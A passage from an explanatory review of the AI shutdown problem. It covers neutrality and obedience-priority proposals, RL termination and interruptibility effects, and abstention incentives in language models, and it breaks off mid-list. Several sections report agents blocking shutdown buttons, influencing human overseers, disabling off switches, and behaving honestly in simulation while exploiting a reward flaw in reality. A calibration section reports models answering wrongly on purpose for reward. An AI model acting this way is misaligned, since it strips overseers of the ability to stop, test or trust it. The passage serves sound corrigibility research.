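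People may also respond badly when the safeguard works. If an agent shuts itself down and its owners restart it with a harder route to shutdown, they defeat the purpose. Conitzer gives an informal proof that nobody would ever build a dangerously capable AI under this scheme, but it relies on four assumptions:

- For every dangerous set of abilities, some weaker set is already enough for the agent to shut itself down.
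- People test an agent with abilities between those two levels before they build a more capable one.
- That agent shuts itself down immediately.
- People then stop building more capable agents.

Conitzer presents the proof mainly to show how much the scheme requires.

Even if it met all these requirements, a shutdown-seeking agent would shut down whenever it could, whether the risk to the data was 50% or zero, so it would not be using shutdown as a fallback in the usual sense. The scheme protects people from an agent that has become too capable, but it does not help an agent of ordinary ability decide when a migration is too risky.

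### Neutrality about when to stop

An agent could also have ordinary goals but no preference about how long it runs. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) calls this condition *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories in which it shuts down after the same number of steps, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

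With complete preferences, the fact-finding agent prefers one run to the other in at least 30 of its 36 pairs of a short and a long run. Under POST, it has no preference in any of them. For example, it chooses at random between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, and it still chooses at random if the long run has 5.

No ordinary utility function can represent this pattern, but Thornley points out that people's choices can be similar. Someone may prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet have no preference between pistachio and either one. They might swap mint with chips for pistachio, and then pistachio for plain mint, ending up with something worse than they started with. Thornley answers that an agent can avoid such sequences by making a plan and sticking to it.

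An agent can rarely choose exactly how long it will run, because almost any action leaves some chance of an early or late shutdown. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule called *Neutrality+*. Under this rule, the agent calculates each action's expected utility for each possible length of run, then adds up the results without weighting them by how likely each length is. The table gives an example.

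| Action | Utility if the run is short | Utility if the run is long | Chance of a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 3 | 10 | 50% |
| Block the button | 2 | 9 | 90% |

Suppose blocking the shutdown button raises the chance of a long run from 0.5 to 0.9, but the effort lowers the utility of a short run from 3 to 2 and of a long run from 10 to 9. An agent that maximises expected utility blocks the button, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.3 is more than 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.5. A neutral agent ignores these probabilities and compares 2 + 9 = 11 for blocking with 3 + 10 = 13 for not blocking, so it leaves the button alone. This would also be true if its only goal were making paperclips, so designers do not first have to teach it human values.

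Unlike an indifferent agent, a neutral agent prepares for shutdown. In the migration, the snapshot raises the utility of a forced stop from −50 to −3 and lowers the utility of finishing from 10 to 9. The two utilities add up to 6 with the snapshot and −40 without it, so the agent takes the snapshot. Because the sum isn't weighted by probability, the agent does this even if the chance of a forced stop is one in a million, when the snapshot is hardly worth taking.

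Ignoring probabilities can also lead to worse choices, as Hudson objects. Suppose someone has ordered the agent to stop, and the order has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The agent can spend its last minute tidying up, which is worth 1 if it shuts down, or preparing for more work, which is worth 5 if it does not. Tidying up is clearly better, but the neutral agent compares 1 with 5 and prepares for more work. Designers could give less weight to long runs, but a fixed weight that suited this case would make the agent neglect long runs when they were likely.

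A neutral agent also cannot be relied on to use shutdown as its own fallback. If the migration carries a 10% risk to the data, the agent may have to choose between switching itself off now and finishing the migration later. These runs have different lengths, so the agent has no preference between them and chooses at random. It would reliably choose a fallback that does not change the length of the run, such as leaving both servers alone until someone shuts it down.

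*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* raises another difficulty. An agent may be able to satisfy its incomplete preferences better by controlling the shutdown button. Suppose people would press the button in 50 of 100 runs, and that 25 of the other runs would go badly and 25 would go well. The agent causes a press in the 25 bad runs and prevents one in 25 of the runs where people would have pressed it, which then go well. The agent still shuts down in 50 runs, and the other 50 now all go well. The agent prefers this result, but people no longer decide which runs to stop.

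A reply to *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* defends Thornley's approach by arguing that interfering with shutdown uses resources and so leaves the agent worse off at every length of run. This is true in the table above, where blocking the button only changes the chance of each length and reduces the agent's payoff by 1 at both. In the 100 runs, however, interference also improves the average long run, so the argument applies only if the resources used are worth more than that improvement.

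### Training neutrality with DReST

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train agents to satisfy POST with a reward function called *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*, or DReST. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row. In each round it can collect coins before it shuts down, and it can press a button to delay shutdown. The reward for collecting a coin is

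λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

The terms are:

- *c* is the value of the coin.
- *m* is the most that the agent could collect in a run of the length it has chosen. Dividing by *m* means that a perfect short run earns as much as a perfect long one, even if the long run offers more coins.
- *i* is the number of the current round.
- *k* is the number of different lengths available.
- *a* is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length as in this one.
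- λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

If the agent had spread its earlier choices evenly, it would have chosen each length (*i* − 1)/*k* times. When it has chosen this length more often than that, the exponent is positive and lowers the reward, and when it has chosen it less often, the exponent is negative and raises the reward.

With two rounds, two available lengths, λ = 0.9, and perfect play, the agent earns 1 in the first round whichever length it chooses. In the second, it earns about 0.95 for choosing the same length again and 1.05 for choosing the other. An agent that always chooses the same length earns 1.95 in total, and one that chooses at random averages just over 2. Alternating would earn 2.05, but the agent cannot do this because it cannot remember or observe its earlier choices. Cullen and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that any policy with the highest expected reward chooses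 evenly between lengths and plays as well as possible within each.

Cullen and colleagues measured both usefulness and neutrality. *Usefulness* is the share of available coins an agent collects, given the run length it has chosen. *Neutrality* is the entropy of its choice of run length. With two lengths, neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. A neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to a split of about 79% to 21%.

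They trained agents on 976 grids with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids whose designs did not appear in training, even in rotated or mirrored form. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written descriptions of such a game and tested it on 1,000 more with higher coin values. The default agents' reward was the value of the coins they collected.

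| | Usefulness, default | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, default | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.96 |

The DReST agents were 11% more useful than the default agents with PPO and 18% more useful with A2C (about 17% using the paper's more precise A2C score of 0.742). The gain surprised Cullen and colleagues because they had designed DReST to make agents neutral. The default agents did better on the training grids and worse on the test grids, so they suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting to the training grids.

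The language model scored higher, but its test was easier because every description offered the same five choices in a different order, with different numbers. In one set of 1,000 descriptions, the model chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, and never chose the three poor options. It took much longer than the default model to reach maximum usefulness.

A further test of 100 prompts gave language models a chance to influence a human overseer. Influencing the overseer raised the expected reward but reduced oversight, while leaving the overseer alone gave a higher reward for each length of run. The default models influenced the overseer 91% of the time and the DReST models 47%. That is a large reduction, but an agent that followed Neutrality+ would never influence the overseer, and 47% is about what choosing at random between the two options would give. Cullen and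 colleagues say they have not yet tested whether agents trained to satisfy POST also follow Neutrality+.

Neutrality is meant to protect people when an agent has learned the wrong goals, so it has to be easier to instil than the right goals. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be, but give two reasons for optimism: trainers can easily observe how long a run lasted, so they can reward the agent accurately, and a simple condition like neutrality may carry over better to new situations.

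### The gains of a longer run

Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much, because a longer run often lets an agent do more good. He compares them to someone who reasons that he will be better off keeping his money whether or not he goes to jail for tax evasion. This reasoning ignores that paying his taxes would make jail less likely. Neutral agents likewise do as well as they can in a run of any given length, but ignore their influence on the length.

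Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or one worth 4 in a long run. A default agent always collects 4. A neutral agent chooses each run half the time and averages 3, but both agents score 1.0 for usefulness. If the larger coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51 and its usefulness would still be 1.0. As Thorstad notes, the loss has no upper limit. He calls such losses a *safety tax*, which may not be worth accepting if agents are less likely to resist shutdown than the proposal's supporters fear.

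Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would measure usefulness in the ordinary sense better than their own measure does. They chose theirs because an agent that maximised its expected coins would have to prefer longer runs, a preference they want to avoid. They also cite Thornley's argument that agents following Neutrality+ would be useful in the ordinary sense because they would act as if they were certain they could not affect when they shut down. They plan to test this.

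Neutrality+ leads to a different loss. An agent that can't directly choose the length of its run wouldn't pick at random between a long run and a short one, but it wouldn't give up any utility to run longer. Suppose the migrating agent has a 50% chance of finishing, for a utility of 10, before its timer runs out. Asking for more time would raise the chance to 95% but lower its utility by 1. The expected utility is 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 if it asks and 5 if it doesn't. But the neutral agent adds the utilities of finishing and not finishing without weighting them by their probabilities. It gets 9 − 1 = 8 for asking and 10 + 0 = 10 for not asking, so it doesn't ask. The operators can avoid this loss by checking the timer themselves, as long as they know that the agent won't remind them.

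### Strict priority for shutdown commands

The last design gives the agent a reason to obey that no other consideration can outweigh. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* starts with an agent whose utility is the value of its task plus a bonus for obeying the current instruction. The bonus has to depend on the instruction, so the agent earns it by shutting down if told to stop and by staying on otherwise.

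A fixed bonus for obeying a shutdown order fails when the remaining tasks are together worth more than the bonus. Suppose obeying is worth 20 and each migration is worth 10. An agent with one migration left stops when ordered, but an agent with three left carries on, because finishing them is worth 30. An infinite bonus would prevent this, but the agent could then no longer tell good work from bad, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 2.

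The solution is to give each outcome two separate numbers, one for obedience and one for the task. The agent compares the first number and looks at the second only to break a tie, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before considering the next. Such utilities are called *lexicographic*. They are also *non-Archimedean*, which here means that no quantity of task value ever adds up to one unit of obedience. After an order to stop, the migrating agent might face these options:

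- shut down cleanly: (1, 0)
- shut down and leave a mess: (1, −15)
- carry on and complete a million migrations: (0, 10,000,000)

It shuts down cleanly. The task values still matter, because they make the agent choose the clean stop over the messy one.

Designers would build in the priority for obedience and let the agent learn only the task values from people's choices. An agent that had to learn both might get the priority wrong. For example, if its training data omitted people's instructions, it would learn to favour shutting down or staying on, whichever people had chosen more often, regardless of the instruction.

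Task values are hard to learn partly because people's preferences can be incomplete too. Developers usually make people pick one of two options, so when an operator cannot rank uptime against data, her answers look like mistakes. The paper proves that an agent never defers to her if it treats its estimate of her utility as certain and believes that she makes mistakes. If she can instead answer that the plans are not comparable, the agent can keep separate utilities for uptime and data and prefer a plan only when it is better overall by both standards. Deferring to her then remains a reasonable choice. In Thornley's proposal, by contrast, the agent is the one that lacks a preference, and only about how long it runs.

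Strict priority works badly when outcomes are uncertain. An absolute rule against killing might forbid an agent to drive, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that shutdown commands avoid much of this problem because they are clear and people can plan for their consequences, for example by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. But the success of a shutdown can also be uncertain. An agent that gave successful shutdown absolute priority would abandon any amount of useful work to raise the chance of success from 99.9999% to 99.99991%. Designers could tell it to ignore differences below 0.1 percentage points, but it would then ignore each of ten steps that lowered the chance by 0.09 points, a total loss of 0.9 points.

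In Carey and Everitt's terms, the rule also governs only the agent's decision to obey an instruction, not its earlier influence on which instruction the human gives. An agent that always obeys gets the same first number whether or not someone orders it to stop, so its preference between those instructions depends on its task values. At a 2% risk, it would obey an order to stop but would still have a reason to discourage the human from giving one.

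Until the agent receives such an order, staying on counts as obedience. It therefore ranks continuing and destroying the data, at (1, −200), above shutting down safely, at (0, 0), and will never shut down on its own initiative, however high the risk. Designers who use this rule need to give the agent other fallbacks, such as doing nothing or asking a human, so that it can avoid a dangerous command without shutting down.

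## How reinforcement learning sets the value of stopping

Most agents learn their preferences about stopping during training, rather than having them specified in advance. The value they place on stopping can depend on details such as how the training code handles the last step of a run.

### The value after the end

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms learn a *value function*, which estimates how much reward the agent will collect from a given state onwards. The agent trains in *episodes*, runs that end with a reset. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the old state towards a target. If the episode continues, the target is

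*r* + *γv*(*s*′),

where *r* is the reward for the step, *s*′ is the new state and *v*(*s*′) is the current estimate of its value. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Correcting one estimate with another in this way is called *bootstrapping*. If the step ends the episode, the target is only *r*, so the algorithm assigns a value of 0 to everything that happens afterwards.

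The agent therefore learns to seek or avoid endings depending on the rewards it would collect by continuing. An ending forfeits 5.8 in reward if continuing is worth 5.8, but avoids a loss of 11 if continuing is worth −11. Adding a constant to every step's reward, as in the twenty-step migration, changes how ending compares with continuing in all these cases.

As in the null-state model, any mess the migrating agent leaves behind counts only if the designers include it in the reward for the last step.

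### Time limits

Training code often resets an episode after a fixed number of steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that designers need to distinguish time limits that are part of the task from those used only for training.

In the *Last Moment* problem, the time limit is part of the task. An agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump into a trap for a reward of 1 and then lose 1 at every later step. The best policy is to jump just before time runs out, so that the task ends before the losses begin. An agent that can observe the remaining time learns to do this. In another test, a simulated hopping robot learned to throw itself forward and fall as its time ran out, to gain a little extra distance. An agent carrying out a migration with a real deadline could learn to leave damage that appears only after the deadline.

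If the limit exists only for training, treating it as a true ending gives the agent conflicting targets for the same state, and it learns their average. Suppose the migrating agent can make a messy stop worth −15 or carry on into a state worth −17. Ignore discounting and the reward for the step itself. If a timeout follows one in five of the agent's attempts to carry on, it learns a value of

0.8 × (−17) + 0.2 × 0 = −13.6,

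and wrongly carries on. The same error can make an agent stop too readily. Carrying on towards a result worth 10 would appear to be worth 8, which is less than a fallback worth 9.

The solution is to keep bootstrapping at timeouts and use *r* alone only when the environment ends the episode. With this change, a hopping robot trained in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements in simulated movement tasks, and notes that researchers often overlook this choice or leave it undocumented. Although these studies are old, the error can still occur in newer algorithms that bootstrap because it comes from the update rule.

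### Rewards learned from demonstrations

When designers cannot write a suitable reward function, an agent can learn one from an expert's example. In *adversarial imitation learning*, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability *D* that an action came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward rises with *D*. Two common formulas for the reward are −log(1 − *D*), which is always positive, and log *D*, which is always negative.

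*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) traces a bias in such methods to the reward of 0 that they implicitly assign after an episode ends. The table uses undiscounted total rewards to show the effect for a migration that takes an expert 30 steps.

| What the agent does | Positive formula | Negative formula |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes in 30 steps, with *D* = 0.9 | 69.1 | −3.2 |
| Dawdles for 200 steps, with *D* = 0.5 | 138.6 | −138.6 |
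| Quits at the first step, with *D* = 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.3 |

The positive reward formula encourages the agent to prolong the task, while the negative one leads it to quit, even though the agent resembles the expert most when it finishes. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the first fault *survival bias*, in which an agent goes round in circles to collect more reward. Researchers can miss the bias if it suits the task they test. For example, the positive formula works well when the agent should survive as long as possible.

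*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* instead adds an "absorbing" state after the end of each run, for both the expert and the agent, and learns a reward for being there. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) gives the formula for the return at the last step:

*r*(last step) + (*γ* + *γ*² + *γ*³ + …) × *r*(absorbing state).

With *γ* = 0.99, the sum in brackets is 99, so even a small reward in the absorbing state can determine whether the agent prefers to finish. The method requires extra code and turns a finite task into an endless one. It also makes the value of stopping depend on how the expert's runs ended. If the expert never abandoned a dangerous migration, the demonstrations don't show when to abandon one.

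### Interruptions during training

Humans may also interrupt an agent while it is learning. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a human shuts it down and brings it in, so it earns 0. Carrying boxes therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers consider carrying more important.

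Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's policy without changing the environment. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite interruptions in training, its own policy eventually becomes the one that would be best if no further interruptions occurred.

Whether an agent has this property depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the value of taking action *a* in state *s*, and both use the same update:

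new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × target.

The learning rate *α* sets how far each estimate moves. The algorithms differ only in the target.

| Algorithm | Target |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | *r* + *γ* × the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) of any next action *a*′ |
| Sarsa | *r* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the next action the agent actually takes |

When the robot goes outside, its best next action is to carry a box, which is worth 1. Q-learning uses that value even if a human then intervenes. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next, which is 1 if it carries the box and 0 if a human intervenes. A human intervenes half the time, so Sarsa learns a value of 0.5. Safe Sarsa, a variant, ignores interruptions by drawing the next action, *a*′, from the robot's own policy instead of using the action the human forced.

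The proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. If humans always interrupted the robot outside, it would never learn the value of carrying boxes. The agent therefore has to ignore some orders during training. In one version, the probability of ignoring an order falls in proportion to 1/log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps so far. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the probability is still about 7% after a million steps, which would be unacceptable for an emergency stop.

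An agent that learns to ignore interruptions has no reason to prepare for them. The migrating agent, for example, would skip its snapshot. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that humans interrupt at 2 a.m. every night, which should put its work in order beforehand. They suggest that getting an agent to prepare like this may need a completely different solution.

Q-learning can also lose its protection if pressing the button ends the episode. If the training code treats the press as a true ending, the target is *r* alone, and a next state worth 10 appears to be worth 5 when humans press the button half the time. Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping after any ending that the environment did not cause. Doing this after a button press would restore the value of 10.

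### Agents whose actions are overridden

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any case where the executed action differs from the one the agent chose. It compares four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its later moves become random, which makes its goal harder to reach.

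| Algorithm | Disables its off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa (the same update as Safe Sarsa) | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The evolution strategy searches directly for policies with a high total reward. Both it and ordinary Sarsa account for overridden actions, so they avoid the whisky but also disable the off switch. The other two algorithms ignore overridden actions, so they leave the switch alone but don't learn that drinking impairs them.

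A Q-learning agent can learn to avoid the whisky without learning to disable the switch if its designers can treat the whisky and the supervisor's intervention differently. They can make the whisky part of the environment by recording the move the agent chose instead of the random one it made, while treating the intervention as an override of the agent's action.

In a third test, an agent could perform a task in simulation or in reality. Doing the task as intended earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 more in either. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first simulated its policy. If the simulated agent exploited the flaw, the supervisor made the real agent abort, which earned −3.

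- Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor kept stopping them.
- Ordinary Sarsa stayed in simulation and exploited the flaw there, for 1.
- The evolution strategy learned to behave honestly in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, for 3.

Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because the supervisor can see that something is wrong. The agent with the highest reward had learned to avoid being stopped. The tests were tiny, but they show that reinforcement learning does not always produce a policy that maximises reward, and that a policy that does may be more dangerous.

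### Goals compatible with training

These results concern situations that agents encounter repeatedly in training. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider an agent that gets a chance to shut down in a new situation. They assume that the agent's learned goal is a reward function, which may differ from the one its trainers used. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In CoinRun, for example, it includes both reaching the coin and reaching the wall.

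Training provides no direct evidence about rewards in states the agent never visited, so those rewards can be rearranged freely and a goal will remain compatible with training. Suppose the agent reaches a new state where one action leads to shutdown, which gives its reward once, and another leads to a state the agent can revisit. After discounting, the revisits count as four visits.

| | Reward for shutdown | Reward per visit to the other state | Value of shutdown | Value of going on |
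|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original goal | 10 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| After swapping the rewards | 2 | 10 | 2 | 40 |

The original goal favours shutdown and the swapped goal favours continuing, but both fit the training data equally well. If the agent can revisit *n* states often enough, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* swapped counterparts that avoid it. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the data therefore avoid shutdown, or 90% when *n* is 9. This is the earlier counting argument restricted to goals that fit the training data.

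The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, that the agent discounts the future only slightly, and that no familiar state is reachable from the new one. If rewards were negative, the fact that an agent that shuts down receives only one would favour shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training is equally likely to select each compatible goal, which lets them turn the share of goals into a probability.

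Thorstad rejects this last assumption. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time. The person could steal it, kill it, frighten children with it or walk away, but the number of bad options hardly affects the chance of walking away. Someone who has learned not to steal other things will apply that lesson to the snake. Thorstad argues that trained models also learn general features of situations, so a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests may honour one it hasn't seen before.

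This is a good reason to doubt the 90%, but an agent whose trainers always rewarded it for finishing might also carry that habit into a similar situation where it should stop. Thorstad accepts that adding shutdown requests and catastrophic risks to training could improve safety, because current training may contain few of either.

An experiment could help decide between the two views. Researchers could train many copies of an agent on the same tasks from different random starting points, then offer each a way to shut down in situations less and less like those in training, and also vary the number of other options. If Krakovna and Kramar's assumption is right, agents should shut down less often when there are more states they can revisit. If Thorstad is right, the choice should depend mainly on what the agents learned about stopping in similar situations, and extra options should matter little.

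In the 2026 DReST experiments, the agents stayed neutral about run length on grids they had never seen, as Thorstad would expect. But the new grids were the same kind of game, so the results provide little evidence about how agents would behave in the completely unfamiliar states in Krakovna and Kramar's proof.

### Reward and the agent's goal

Krakovna and Kramar allow that an agent may not learn to optimise its training reward, citing Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argues that reward is primarily a signal that changes a policy by strengthening whatever produced the rewarded behaviour. The resulting agent may pursue something that accompanied reward in training rather than reward itself.

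A designer cannot tell how much an agent values stopping from the reward function alone. If an agent tries stopping in one of every 1,000 training runs, 10,000 runs give the algorithm only about ten examples of what follows a stop. If all ten stops came after error messages and earned good rewards, the agent might learn to stop at error messages without learning to stop at danger. Another agent with the same reward function might try stopping in more varied situations and learn a more useful rule.

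Turner's argument matters less for an agent that chooses actions using a learned value function, because that function explicitly estimates future reward. Setting the estimate to 0 after an episode ends therefore directly affects the agent's choices. But its estimates for unfamiliar states may still be badly wrong.

The argument also limits what Krakovna and Kramar's theorem can predict. If training produces a collection of habits instead of a goal, swapping the rewards of two states does not describe another agent that training might have produced. Such an agent is not necessarily safe, because a habit of continuing can be as strong as a preference for it. Clark considers it an open empirical question whether the most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

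### Stability under small changes

An agent that reliably shuts down in testing will face somewhat different conditions in use. Gunter and colleagues study whether it will still shut down after small changes to its environment, whereas Krakovna and Kramar assume conditions completely different from those in training.

Their first result covers agents that are close to optimal for a known reward function. Suppose every policy within 0.2 of the optimal value reaches a safe state in at most 20 steps on average. In a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within 0.1 of the optimal value then reaches one in at most 21 steps on average. The theorem requires the safe states to be isolated, in the sense given earlier. Otherwise, an arbitrarily small change to the environment can let the agent play dead, and nearly optimal policies may then never shut down.

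The second result applies to a fixed policy, such as a language model whose weights do not change. The model's input has an internal representation as a list of numbers, and similar inputs usually have similar representations. Gunter and colleagues prove that a tiny change in these representations, or in how the environment responds, can suddenly raise the probability of shutdown but cannot suddenly lower it. For small enough changes, the drop in that probability is less than the size of the change multiplied by

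*m*(1 + *m*) × (number of safe states).

Here *m* is roughly how many steps the agent tends to run before it shuts down. With one safe state and *m* = 10, the multiplier is 110, so a change of size 0.0001 lowers the probability of shutdown by at most 1.1 percentage points. With *m* = 1,000, the multiplier is about a million, and the bound is too loose to be useful for a change of that size. So the guarantee is weakest for agents that run for a long time. The measure of change also grows with the number of states, which is enormous for a language model.

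This second result doesn't cover further training, because training changes the policy. Gunter and colleagues suggest extending the work to compare a language model before and after fine-tuning.

They also warn that the guarantee may weaken as models improve. A more capable model is better at telling a test from real use, so its internal representations of the two may be further apart even when the inputs look alike to developers. Developers can measure that distance directly, which would at least show them when a successful shutdown test is no longer evidence of how the model will behave in real use.

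## What language-model agents learn about stopping, and what they do

Developers also train language models with rewards, so a model's tendency to stop depends partly on how those developers score stopping. The simplest case is a model that can either answer a question or say that it doesn't know. Agents that can quit a task, ask for help or obey an order to shut down face harder versions of the same choice.

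### Why guessing pays

Many tests score a correct answer as 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", as 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues call this *binary grading*. A model whose best guess has a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under binary grading, whatever the model believes about the answer.

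Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" use binary grading and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts. In SWE-bench, one of the nine, models try to fix software faults, and a patch that fails the tests scores the same as no patch.

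Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and announce the penalty in advance. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target *t*. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). If *p* is the chance that the model's answer is right, answering is worth

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above 0 only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

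The database migration follows the same rule. Finishing earns 10 and destroying the data loses 200, so the penalty is 20 times the reward. The confidence target is therefore 20/21, or about 95.2%, which means the agent stops when the risk is above 4.8%.

A penalty for wrong answers can change which agent scores higher. Suppose two programming agents each face 100 faults. The first submits a patch for every fault and repairs 70. The second submits 75 patches, of which 68 work, and abstains on the rest. Under binary grading, the first agent wins by 70 to 68. A 75% target sets the penalty at 3 points per wrong patch, so the first agent scores 70 − 3 × 30 = −20 and the second scores 68 − 3 × 7 = 47. The second agent would lead with any penalty above about 0.09 points.

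Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the target so that a model can adjust to it. One model can then be the best at every target. If graders keep the penalty secret, a model that does well under a mild penalty may do badly under a severe one. The researchers also want targets added to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, because otherwise a model that abstains sensibly might do well on a specialised test and still fall behind on the tests that developers compete on.

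A confidence target works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Plaut describes a test of 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, which measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its chosen answer. In models fine-tuned for chat, this confidence did not match how often the models were right, and the match was no better in more capable models. Under a 75% target, a model that was 90% confident but right only 70% of the time would answer, and would lose 0.2 points per question on average.

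But answers to which the models assigned higher probabilities were still more likely to be right, and this relationship was stronger in more capable models. Developers could therefore correct for the mismatch, for example by making an overconfident model abstain when its probability is below 95% instead of 75%.

### Training models to abstain

Developers can also build the penalty into training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) discusses two earlier methods that do this. TruthRL makes the penalty for a wrong answer equal to the reward for a right one, which amounts to a confidence target of 50%. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. With either method, each model suits only one target, but a medical service and a trivia game would need very different ones. The paper proposes RLEC, which lets users adjust the target, and reports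 that it largely preserves a model's general abilities.

Developers can reward abstaining instead of penalising errors more heavily. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.3, answering has the higher expected score only when the model's confidence is above 30%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can significantly reduce wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models.

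A model may abstain more often without becoming more cautious. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies reward functions that encourage models to state their confidence accurately. With some of these functions, a model can get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose.

Suppose a model gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then loses twice the squared difference between its stated confidence and that score. If it has a 30% chance of being right and states that confidence, it averages 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12 points. If it says "I don't know" and states a confidence of 0, it gets 0 points, because the response counts as wrong and the model predicted that correctly. The model therefore learns to give up on questions it would sometimes get right. Without the doubling, answering with honest confidence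 would average 0.09 points, which is better than giving up.

In the experiments, models trained with exploitable rewards usually became less accurate, and abstention generally rose as accuracy fell. Abstention generally fell when models were trained with rewards they could not exploit in this way.

### From answers to tasks

These studies train models to answer questions. Their results carry over only partly to agents, but the basic incentive is the same. If training gives the migrating agent a reward of 10 for finishing and 0 for everything else, continuing has an expected reward of 10(1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk of destroying the data. That is positive at any risk below 100%, so the agent learns never to stop. Because the reward leaves out the damage, the agent keeps going even when its designers would want it to stop.

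Adding a penalty of 200 for lost data restores the threshold of 4.8%, but only if the grader always notices the loss. Suppose it notices half of the losses and rewards the others as finished migrations. Going on is then worth

10(1 − *p*) + *p*(0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 200) = 10 − 105*p*,

and the threshold rises to about 9.5%. A wrong answer to a maths problem is easy to detect. Damage from an agent may lie outside anything that the grader checks, such as a deleted backup that no test of the new server would reveal.

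Stopping is also more complicated for an agent than for a model that only answers questions. An agent that quits during a database migration may leave the database partly migrated, whereas answering "I don't know" leaves no unfinished work. The agent also has many chances to stop, and a reward given only at the end does not indicate which one it should have taken. Asking a question may help the agent finish the job, so asking needs a different reward from giving up.

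Someone who uses a finished model usually can't change its rewards, but can change its instructions.

### Giving agents permission to quit

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, by Bonagiri and colleagues, tested whether instructions alone would make agents quit risky tasks. It covered 12 models and 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a test in which one language model simulates the tools that another uses. The simulated tools include bank accounts, patient records and smart locks. The users mean no harm, but their requests omit important information, and the simulator creates situations in which the omission is likely to matter. In one example, a user asks an agent to give Alice Smith delivery access, and an agent that does not check might let in the wrong person.

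Each model attempted every task with three different prompts:

- The baseline prompt did not mention quitting.
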